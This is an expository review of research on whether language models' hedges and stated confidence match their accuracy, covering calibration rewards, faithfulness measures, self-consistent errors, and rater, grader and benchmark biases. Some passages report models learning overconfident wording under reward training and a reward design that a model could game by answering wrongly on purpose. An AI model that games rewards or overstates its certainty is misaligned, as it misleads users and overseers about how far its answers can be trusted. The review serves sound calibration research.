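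The usual way to train a reasoning model is to reward right answers and nothing else. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A right answer stated with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one costs 0.81. One might worry that a model could play safe by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with 0% confidence. But if an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states exactly $p$, the expected reward is

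$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which is higher for better answers and zero for a deliberately wrong one. The trick would pay if the reward contained only the confidence term, a flaw that Damani and colleagues point out in earlier methods. It could also pay with a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. At $p = 0.3$ the expected reward would be about -0.31, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose.

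Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the needed paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
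| Right answers and confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only on right answers was correct on 63% of the HotpotQA questions. Its ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, so it must have assigned nearly 100% confidence to every answer. The added term fixed this and barely lowered accuracy, to 62.1%. On other question sets, though, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

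*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar gain, with ECE falling from 0.383 to 0.049. Only 36% of the trained model's answers were right, so stating about 36% confidence every time would also have given a low ECE, but with a Brier score of 0.23. The actual score was 0.166, so the training at least partly taught the model to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

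Other models may learn less from the same reward. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B, a newer model already trained to reason. ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, so the model had learned to state lower confidence overall without getting better at identifying which problems it was likely to get wrong. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

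They trace this to the favoured values. Before training, fewer than 5% of the answers from each of three models had a stated confidence below 50%. This kind of training can only reward numbers that the model tries. If the model states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push towards or away from that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it and $J$ is the average reward. For a number that the model uses once in a hundred answers, the push is only a hundredth of the difference between that number's expected reward and the average, so even a much better number gains ground slowly. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the model on examples spread evenly over the scale. With this preparation, five different reward methods improved in both calibration and discrimination.

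The same obstacle probably applies to hedges. A model that writes "I'm not sure" in one answer out of a hundred would rarely be rewarded for it, even when it was the right thing to write.

### Do better numbers bring better hedges?

No published study appears to have tested whether training a model to state more accurate numerical confidence also makes its unprompted hedges more accurate. The closest evidence comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who also had models pick which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on stated numbers did not improve these choices, and training on the choices did not improve the numbers. Training on both tasks together improved both for GPT-4.1-mini but made the choices worse for Llama-3.1-70B. If the skill doesn't carry over from one explicit question about confidence to another, there is little reason to assume that it carries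 over to unprompted hedges.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a numerical confidence for each sentence, then had another model rewrite the text with matching hedges. Keeping the steps separate lets users choose a hedging style without new training. It also avoids a common result of reward training, in which a model comes to repeat the same few phrases. But because the hedges come from the rewriting step, the method can't show whether the first model's own wording improved.

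Training a model directly on hedged sentences does seem to change its unprompted wording. Tao and colleagues estimated Qwen3-8B's confidence on 200 SimpleQA questions by sampling repeated answers, then trained it on sentences hedged to match. Under the plain prompt, its AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.58 on other SimpleQA questions and from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. However, the training sentences for the lowest confidence level were refusals, which count towards these scores, so some of the gain may come from the model learning when to decline.

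A direct test would take little effort, because Damani and colleagues have released their models. Researchers could ask the same plain questions of the model trained only on right answers and the model also trained on confidence, then count the hedges in each model's right and wrong answers.

### Agreement between measures

If a model hedges more when its stated numerical confidence is low, that supports reading its hedges as expressions of doubt, much as the correlation with the VIX supports the newspaper index. But a model's false belief can affect both its hedges and its numbers, whereas reporters and investors are different people, so one group doesn't automatically share the other's mistakes.

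Steyvers and colleagues produced a case in which a model's stated confidence agreed with the consistency of its answers, but both overstated its accuracy. In their main experiment, they converted the consistency of the model's repeated answers into measured accuracy before using it as a training target. In a variation, they skipped the conversion and trained the model to state its consistency directly. The stated numbers then reflected how often the model repeated an answer, even when the answer was wrong. On the general knowledge questions, ECE was 0.31 without the conversion and 0.05 with it, while AUROC hardly differed. Finding the error required the answer key, because comparing the stated numbers with the consistency scores would not have revealed it.

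## Hedges compared with the model's own consistency

Some researchers judge hedges by faithfulness, the agreement between a model's wording and its internal confidence. By this standard, a model that alternates between two cities when asked repeatedly for a country's capital should hedge even when its answer is correct. Researchers can test faithfulness without knowing the correct answers.

### The argument over what hedges should report

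Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model can't hedge about errors it has no sign of. If its answers vary when someone repeats a question, it could learn to express that variation in words. But if it has absorbed a falsehood and always repeats it, it may have no sign that it is wrong. They call such errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix. A faithful hedge means that the model might give a conflicting answer if asked again.

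They also point out that refusing to answer, the usual alternative to hedging, withholds many right answers. In the studies they review, confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.85. They simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. To cut wrong answers to 5% of all questions by declining the least certain ones, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even then, about one in eight of the answers it still gave would be wrong. A model that hedges can give every answer and mark the doubtful ones.

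One objection is that users care about errors. Someone who misses a train because a chatbot gave the wrong time gains nothing from knowing it would have given the same wrong time again. Yona, Geva and Matias compare a faithful model to a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. But patients trust that doctor partly because the firm diagnoses are usually right. If those diagnoses were often wrong, the doctor would still be honest, but patients shouldn't rely on the distinction.

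Faithfulness therefore helps readers only to the extent that consistent answers are more often right. They usually are, since consistency across repeated samples was among the better predictors of accuracy in the comparisons with stated numbers. How far the two standards diverge depends on how many errors a model repeats consistently.

### Counting contradictions

The standard method comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They take a claim $A$ from the model's answer, put the same question to the model $k$ more times, and have another model judge whether each new claim $A_i$ contradicts the original:

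$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

The researchers used 20 samples per question. On 100 examples, the resulting scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on their own judgments of which answers contradicted each other.

Suppose a model says that a bridge "probably" opened in 1931, and ten more samples give these answers.

| Sampled answer | Times | Contradicts 1931? |
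|---|---|---|
| "1931" | 5 | No |
| "The early 1930s" | 1 | No |
| "1932" | 2 | Yes |
| "1929" | 1 | Yes |
| "I don't know" | 1 | No |

Three of the ten responses contradict the claim, so the internal confidence is 0.7. This counts the one "I don't know" as agreement, which seems generous. Liu and Cohan count a response that neither supports nor contradicts the claim as half a contradiction, which would lower the result to 0.65.

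Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the model's confidence. At a true confidence of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14, and with 20 samples it is still 0.10. If a model departs from its usual answer 10% of the time, all ten samples will still match about a third of the time.

The estimate also depends on the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. A lower temperature makes answers more alike, so the same model appears more confident. Training also affects the estimate. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally made the consistency of repeated answers less well calibrated to accuracy, although consistency became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Measurements of internal confidence may therefore not be comparable between studies that use different settings.

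### The faithfulness score

Yona, Aharoni and Geva compare internal confidence with decisiveness, which they define as the probability a reader would give the claim judging only by its wording. For an answer with $n$ claims,

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl|\text{dec}(A_j) - \text{conf}(A_j)\bigr|$$

If "probably" has a decisiveness of 0.7, the answer about the bridge gets a perfect 1. A plain "It opened in 1931", with a decisiveness of 1, gets 0.7. A very doubtful version with a decisiveness of 0.3 gets 0.6, because the score penalises too much hedging as well as too little.

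A simple average of these scores would favor models that rarely contradict themselves. A model with an average internal confidence of 0.95 would score 0.95 without ever hedging. So Yona, Aharoni and Geva sort the answers into ten groups by internal confidence, average the scores within each group, and give every group equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5.

In their tests, five GPT and Gemini models never hedged when given a plain prompt, and scored 0.52 to 0.57. When the models were told to hedge, the best score was 0.70, by Gemini Ultra on questions about mostly obscure people and works. Yona, Geva and Matias put leading models in 2026 at about 0.5 to 0.7.

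Both papers, like Liu and Cohan, treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is correct for a model that never hedges, but not in general. If every answer has the same decisiveness $d$, the expected score is

$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

This is 0.5 when $d = 1$, but 0.71 when $d = 0.7$ and 0.75 when $d = 0.5$. A model that wrote "probably" in every answer would score 0.71, which beats every result in the 2024 study, although its hedges would carry no information. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may mean only that a model hedges more, not that it hedges in the right places. The correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence is a safer guide because uniform hedging can't raise it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of their best results and found only a weak correlation.

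### The internal confidence behind each phrase

The faithfulness score assumes that a model uses hedges as people do, but a model might use them in a consistent way of its own. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility in their 13 models on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the internal confidence of all the sentences in which a model used it. This average resembles marker confidence, but is calculated from consistency instead of accuracy.

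Within a dataset, these averages were fairly steady. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average to predict the internal confidence of new sentences containing it, the typical error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When they applied averages from one dataset to another, the typical error was 0.12 to 0.29.

These are some of the averages for Qwen3-32B, an openly available model.

| Phrase | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | PopQA (people and works) | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | SciQ (science exams) |
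|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "presumably" | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| "apparently" | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The consistency of a model's answers, like their accuracy, depends at least as much on the questions as on the hedging phrase. Answers hedged with "possibly" on a science exam are far more consistent than answers hedged with "probably" on obscure facts. On most datasets, consistency also differs little between phrases. On SimpleQA, the highest and lowest phrases are only 0.11 apart, and "might" ranks above "probably". Averaged over the 13 models, internal confidence varied by about 24% of its mean between datasets for the same phrase, and by about 20% between phrases on the same dataset.

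Some of the bunching may come from the method, because Liu and Cohan's judge appears to compare the whole sentence, including the hedge, with the new samples. For example, Qwen3-32B's sentence "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia" received an internal confidence of 1.00, although "uncertain" averaged 0.35 on that dataset. If the new samples also expressed uncertainty about Belgrade, the judge could have rated them consistent with the sentence even though the model was unsure of the answer.

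### Whether a model hedges and which hedge it picks

The order of the phrases looks more stable than their confidence values. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's phrases by internal confidence on every dataset and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.68 or higher for 11 of the 13 models. But they had counted "no hedge" as a phrase, and when they removed it, the correlation fell for 11 models.

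| Model | With "no hedge" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Median of all 13 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

Unhedged sentences tend to be the most consistent on every dataset, so the rankings look similar across datasets even when the order of the hedges changes. Whether a model hedges is therefore more informative than which hedge it picks. This favors basing a hedging index on a simple count of hedged answers rather than a scale that weights each phrase separately.

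The size of the drop is hard to explain, though. If six phrases have a rank correlation of 0.27, adding a seventh that always comes first raises it to only 0.54, and the effect is smaller with more phrases. Qwen3-32B's 0.88 may partly reflect Liu and Cohan's way of averaging correlations, which gives extra weight to values close to 1.

Leaving out a hedge also signals more confidence here than in ordinary conversation, because the prompt asked for hedges. Unhedged sentences aren't always the most consistent. On SciQ, GPT-5's unhedged sentences had an average internal confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for those with "most likely".

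Liu and Cohan told four models that they had "excellent self-awareness" of their confidence. This didn't help, and the phrases became even more tightly bunched in all four.

### Reasoning models

A resampled reasoning trace is hard to compare with the original step by step, because it may take a completely different route. Gani and colleagues instead kept the text before each step fixed, generated ten continuations, and measured the share consistent with the original step. To limit computation, they did this for at most 20 steps per trace. They also estimated internal confidence in two other ways, from token probabilities alone and from token probabilities combined with hidden states, the model's internal activations. They tested seven models on five sets of questions covering mathematics, science, law and other subjects, but did not run every test on every model.

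For the two models Gani and colleagues tested most fully, faithfulness averaged 0.66 and 0.67 with resampling and 0.73 to 0.78 with the other methods. These scores aren't comparable with the 0.5 to 0.7 range, because they are averaged only over the confidence levels each model reached. A model whose internal confidence is always around 0.9 can score about 0.9 on this version of the measure by never hedging.

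The three methods also gave different results for the same traces. For single steps, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.45 with token probabilities, 0.21 with the hidden-state measure and 0.16 with resampling. A study that used only token probabilities would have found the wording much more faithful than one that used only resampling.

Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long reasoning traces. These are the results on graduate-level questions, using the hidden-state measure.

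| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The reasoning versions sounded much less sure, hesitating and correcting themselves more, although their internal confidence rose slightly. This fits the evidence that words like "wait" are partly a habit of reasoning models. Prompts meant to make hedges more faithful barely changed the average score.

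Wording that matches a model's internal confidence can still greatly overstate its accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, the smaller of the two main models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, had an average decisiveness of 0.68 and an average internal confidence, measured by resampling, of 0.65, but it got only 6% of the questions right.

### Errors that repeat

Consistent and inconsistent answers can each be right or wrong. Suppose a perfectly faithful model gives 100 answers and hedges exactly those that change when someone repeats the question.

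| Answers | Number | Faithful wording | As a warning of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 60 | No hedge | Correct |
| Consistent and wrong | 12 | No hedge | Missed error |
| Inconsistent and right | 10 | Hedge | False alarm |
| Inconsistent and wrong | 18 | Hedge | Correct warning |

The hedges flag 18 of the 30 errors and 10 of the 70 right answers, for an AUROC of 0.73. The model could do better by hedging more strongly where its answers vary more, but the AUROC would reach only 0.77 even if this perfectly separated errors from right answers among the inconsistent ones. A hedge based on consistency cannot distinguish the 12 consistent errors from the 60 consistent right answers.

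Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors in models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about the same number of self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

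If that trend continues, hedges based on consistency will flag a shrinking share of errors even as models improve. In the example, halving the inconsistent errors to 9 would leave 21 errors in total, and hedges would flag 43% of them, down from 60%.

Tan and colleagues also tested how well several methods distinguish errors from correct answers. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because an error that never varies can't look more variable than a correct answer.

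The other methods better show what a model could hedge. When Tan and colleagues asked the models whether their answers were true, the probability of "true" separated self-consistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75. Probes, small classifiers trained on the models' hidden states, reached 0.75 to 0.86, and 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on one question set and tested on another. The models therefore often contained some sign of these errors, although the probes may partly have detected difficult questions rather than errors.

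This weakens the claim that models can't hedge about consistent errors. It also exposes a problem with the faithfulness standard. If a model always repeated a wrong answer but used its hidden states to hedge it, the hedge would help the reader. The faithfulness score would still penalise the hedge as unnecessary, because the model's internal confidence, measured by resampling, would be 1.

A second model can also help detect errors, because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues added a probe of a second model's hidden states, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93. A second model can therefore catch errors that resampling the first would never reveal, but the warning comes from the second model rather than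 from the first one's hedges.

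## Why hedges and errors come apart

Language models give most of their wrong answers without a hedge, even though their hidden states often contain some sign of the error. They also hedge answers that are almost certainly right. Besides doubt, how often a model hedges depends on the people who rate its answers, the tests used to rank it, habits of style, and the way users phrase their requests. Similarly, a newspaper's politics could change how often it prints "uncertainty", regardless of what is happening to policy.

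### Raters who prefer plain answers

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedges even slightly, the chatbot can learn to leave them out.

Zhou and colleagues looked for this effect in models available in 2023. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models without preference training used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the preference-trained versions did the opposite. The researchers then had an openly available reward model score responses to questions about capital cities, using 30 wordings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges -1.86. In the human comparisons used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts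 raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose.

They conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, but the last pair of figures only weakly supports this. Hedged answers are wrong more often, so a rater who cared only about the truth would also reject them more often. If each pair had one right and one wrong answer, and hedges appeared at the rates Sadi and colleagues measured, such a rater would reject about 69% of the hedged answers. In the preference data, raters rejected 53%. Many of those pairs probably didn't differ in correctness, but 53% is low enough that a dislike of hedges isn't needed to explain it.

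The reward model test is more convincing because it varies the wording and keeps the question the same. Even in this test, plain statements outscore expressions of certainty by more than expressions of certainty outscore hedges. The reward model seems to give lower scores for any extra phrase, as well as for doubt.

The evidence for newer models is thin. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise models for admitting uncertainty, but it reports no new measurements. Yona, Geva and Matias cite several studies in which training after the initial text-prediction stage made models more overconfident. Nobody appears to have repeated the count of hedges in chosen and rejected texts with preference data from 2025 or 2026. Raters aren't the only possible cause, since rewarding a model only for right answers was enough to push its stated confidence to nearly 100%.

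*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes adding a penalty of $|\hat{p} - z|$ to the training reward, where $\hat{p}$ is the probability the model gives its answer and $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This would probably backfire, because the penalty rewards overconfidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ when the model gives it 70%, but only 0.30 when the model gives it 100%. Squaring the difference, as the Brier score does, would fix this.

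People can make good use of accurate hedges, although one defence of confident wording is that users want it. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a trivia game with 25 participants in each version. Over 50 rounds, players gained a point for relying on a right answer from an AI assistant, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for choosing to look the answer up. When the assistant hedged all its wrong answers and no others, players made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, the assistant gave five wrong answers in confident language during the first 20 rounds. Players then averaged only 86% in the later rounds, although the wording was accurate by then. In a version where the assistant instead hedged five right answers, players recovered to 98%. Misplaced confidence therefore seems to do more lasting damage than needless hedging, though these figures overstate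 people's skill because Zhou and colleagues excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants.

### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Developers also choose between versions of a model by their test scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns zero, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero.

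If an error costs $L$ points, the expected score of a guess becomes

$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$.

| Penalty for an error | Guess at $p=0.3$ | Guess at $p=0.6$ | Guess at $p=0.95$ | "I don't know" | Guess only if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | -0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | -1.80 | -0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 9 | -6.00 | -3.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |

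*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". This scoring can rank a model higher even when it makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

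Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, and they tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted the best score would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, a version of the safeguard raised the score at every penalty. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better to decline every question.

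OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, adds that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. But declining also loses some right answers. In the simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias, raising the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 reduces that loss only from 52% to about 28%.

The argument from test scores explains guessing better than it explains missing hedges. A test that checks only the answer gives "I think it's Dodoma" the same point as "It's Dodoma", so a model gains nothing by hedging. But it can also hedge a guess without losing points, unless the grader marks hedged answers down. The 2025 version of the argument explicitly leaves hedging out of its analysis.

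Penalising errors could make hedges look less informative. Suppose a model learns to decline to answer whenever its confidence is below 75%. The remaining errors are mostly ones made with fairly high confidence, which are the hardest to hedge. The model's AUROC over the answers it still gives may therefore fall, even though it has become more honest.

### Graders who mistake a hedge for an error

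Many tests use a language model to grade answers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested whether such graders mark hedged answers down. They took 2,000 answers that people had already marked right or wrong, had GPT-4o add hedges or expressions of certainty, and had people check the results. Five models then graded each answer against a reference answer.

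| Grader | Right answers accepted, plain | Right answers accepted, hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

These figures are for answers that GPT-4 originally wrote. With answers from another chatbot, GPT-4o's drop was smaller, from 88.9% to 82.3%. Hedging barely affected human graders, whose accuracy on a sample of 100 answers was 87.3% for plain wording and 87.0% for hedged wording.

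Some of the added hedges are so oddly worded that it is understandable for graders to mark the answers down. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a grader could take for a refusal. The graders are also older models, and the larger ones were mostly less affected, so today's models may do better. But the bias against hedges was large when graders picked the better of two answers. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons when neither hedged and only 22.8% when its answers contained hedges. Using such a judge to provide training rewards would teach a model to stop hedging.

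The same bias can create a false link between hedges and errors. Suppose a model is right on 60% of 1,000 answers and hedges a random fifth of them, so its hedging is unrelated to its accuracy. As a grader, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of plain right answers and 73.7% of hedged ones, and it rejected 82.1% of plain wrong answers and 88.6% of hedged ones. At these rates it would mark 51% of the hedged answers wrong, compared with 37% of the others, even though the true figure is 40% for both. Hedges would then appear to predict errors with an AUROC of about 0.55, close to the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues found with human graders. Studies should therefore remove hedges before grading answers automatically, just as they should remove the facts before scoring hedges.

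### Hedging as a habit of style

Models also use phrases that express doubt without specifying what is uncertain. Asim Bakhshi's *Saying More Than They Know* compares 75 argumentative essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four recent models. A language model labelled each sentence for two kinds of marker. "Genuine" markers point to evidence or indicate a degree of confidence, as in "judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond". "Performed" markers describe a matter as complicated without explaining why ("deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers") or mention a condition without spelling it out ("it depends on how one defines causation").

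The models' essays had 0.114 performed markers per sentence, compared with 0.057 for experts and 0.058 for non-experts, or roughly 12 per essay against 5. Of the models' 75 essays, 18 ended by leaving the question open, compared with two of the experts' essays.

The difference in style is probably real, but the division of hedges into genuine and performed is less convincing because it depends on the form of the phrase, not on what the writer knew. If a model habitually wrote "probably" in every sentence, those hedges would be labelled genuine, while a philosopher who wrote "it depends on how one defines causation" and then gave the definitions could be labelled as performing. Bakhshi did not fully check the labels against human readers' judgments. The models were also instructed to "engage honestly with uncertainty", unlike the human writers. Bakhshi thinks this made the models perform less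 hesitancy, but it could equally have made them perform more.

The doubling also matters less for hedge counts than it might seem to, because the usual word lists don't include phrases like "deeply nuanced". Genuine markers, which include "may", "probably" and "perhaps" along with words like "must", were slightly less common in the models' essays (0.242 per sentence) than in the experts' (0.283). A better test of the distinction would check whether genuine markers, but not performed ones, predict errors on questions with known answers.

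In reasoning text, some hedges are even associated with higher confidence. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, used a regression to find phrases that predict how much probability seven models give their final answer on multiple-choice questions. "Maybe" and "perhaps" were among the phrases associated with higher probability. One possible reason is that models write "maybe" while going through the options, without then giving their final answer a lower probability.

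To test whether the phrases cause overconfidence, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five strongest ones. Calibration error fell for six of the seven models and was unchanged for the other. But calibration error also fell for five of the seven when the models were told to use the same phrases more. Since opposite instructions had similar effects, the phrases are unlikely to be the main cause. Accuracy also changed a great deal. Encouraging the phrases lowered the small Phi-4 model's accuracy from 66% to 25%, about the level of random guessing, even though its calibration error improved from 0.285 to 0.132.

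### Caution and the wording of a request

Caution about harm could also weaken the link between hedges and errors. A model may hedge the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen more than the year the drug first went on sale, even if it is more likely to get the dose right. Nobody appears to have measured how much hedging comes from this caution.

There is better evidence that the request matters. In *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a student experiment published on the forum LessWrong, three small commercial models answered 50 opinion questions and 50 factual questions, each in three versions. One version invited caveats, one was the question alone, and one added "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini scored the hedging in all 900 answers from 0 to 4.

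| Request | Opinion questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invites caveats | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Bare question | 1.59 | 0.07 |
| Demands a straight answer | 0.43 | 0.00 |

The scale is rough, since a person who rescored 100 answers agreed exactly with GPT-4o-mini on 67% of them. Models can also be expected to stop hedging when told to. More informative are the factual questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet* and the boiling point of water, which these models almost certainly got right in every version, although the experiment didn't check. Hedging on the factual questions still fell from 0.81 to zero, though there were probably few or no errors for it to track.

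The wording of the request also affects the measured gap between the models. When the request invited caveats, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.99 and GPT-4o-mini averaged 1.26. On the bare question, they averaged 0.89 and 0.80.

### Comparing hedges at equal error rates

Baker and colleagues tested for political slant by comparing newspapers that covered the same events. The equivalent for language models is to compare hedging across models, prompts or topics with equal error rates. If two topics have the same share of wrong answers but the model hedges far more on one, something other than the risk of error is probably causing the difference.

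To run the test, researchers could ask each question about 20 times, use half of the answers to estimate the model's error rate on that question, and group questions with similar rates. They would then count the hedges in the other half. Using the same answers for both steps would put some questions in the wrong group by luck and could create a link between the groups and the hedges.

In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions on medicine and 1,000 on geography.

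| Topic | Error rate of group | Questions | Share hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 10% | 800 | 40% |
| Medicine | 40% | 200 | 50% |
| Geography | 10% | 200 | 5% |
| Geography | 40% | 800 | 15% |

Overall, the model hedges 42% of its answers on medicine and 13% on geography, but it is wrong on 16% of the medical questions and 34% of the geography questions. Ranking the two topics by hedging rate would therefore get the order of their error rates backwards. The slant is the gap in hedging at equal error rates, where the model hedges medicine 35 percentage points more than geography. Within each topic, the model hedges 10 points more on the harder group of questions than on the easier one, so its hedges carry some information about errors.

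Combining the topics hides that information. Suppose hedges are equally common in right and wrong answers within each group. The AUROC is then slightly above 0.5 for each topic, but 0.48 for both together. Measuring hedging against each topic's baseline avoids this.

The test is simpler for prompts because the same model can answer the same questions under both wordings. Researchers only need to check that the wording didn't also change the error rate. Models are harder to compare. Two models might each be wrong on 40% of a group of questions, one because it guesses and the other because it always repeats the same misconceptions. Only the first gives inconsistent answers that could lead it to hedge, so a difference in hedging between the two may not reflect style. Matching models on consistency as well as error rate would help. Like the comparison of left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers,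 the test can't detect a habit that all the sources share.

### Teaching models to hedge

Researchers have tried to train models so that the confidence they express in words matches their accuracy, a goal often called linguistic calibration. In *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence through Linguistic Calibration* (2022), Sabrina Mielke and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a chatbot's internal states whether its answer was right, then had the chatbot phrase the answer with matching confidence. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Neil Band and colleagues rewarded a model for writing paragraphs that helped a simulated reader make well-calibrated predictions about related questions. Because this reward depends on how useful the hedges are to the reader, a model gains little by hedging everything equally.

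Prompting takes fewer resources, but its results vary. A one-sentence instruction to hedge made hedges much more informative for most of the models Tao and colleagues tested, but telling models that they had excellent self-awareness had no effect in Liu and Cohan's experiment. Yona, Geva and Matias consider the early results from prompting and fine-tuning promising, but they identify two problems with training on examples of good hedges.

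First, the training examples go out of date because they stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes. Suppose a model is unsure of the capital of Vanuatu and researchers train it to write "I think it's Port Vila". If later training teaches it the fact properly, the hedge it learned is now wrong.

A second reason is that a model may learn when hedges usually appear instead of learning to detect its own doubt. For example, it might hedge whenever a question names an obscure person. On a set that mixes famous and obscure people, this would give a good AUROC, because models make more errors about obscure people. But a reader would learn from the hedges only that the person is obscure. Comparing how often the model hedges on right and wrong answers about equally obscure people would reveal the problem.

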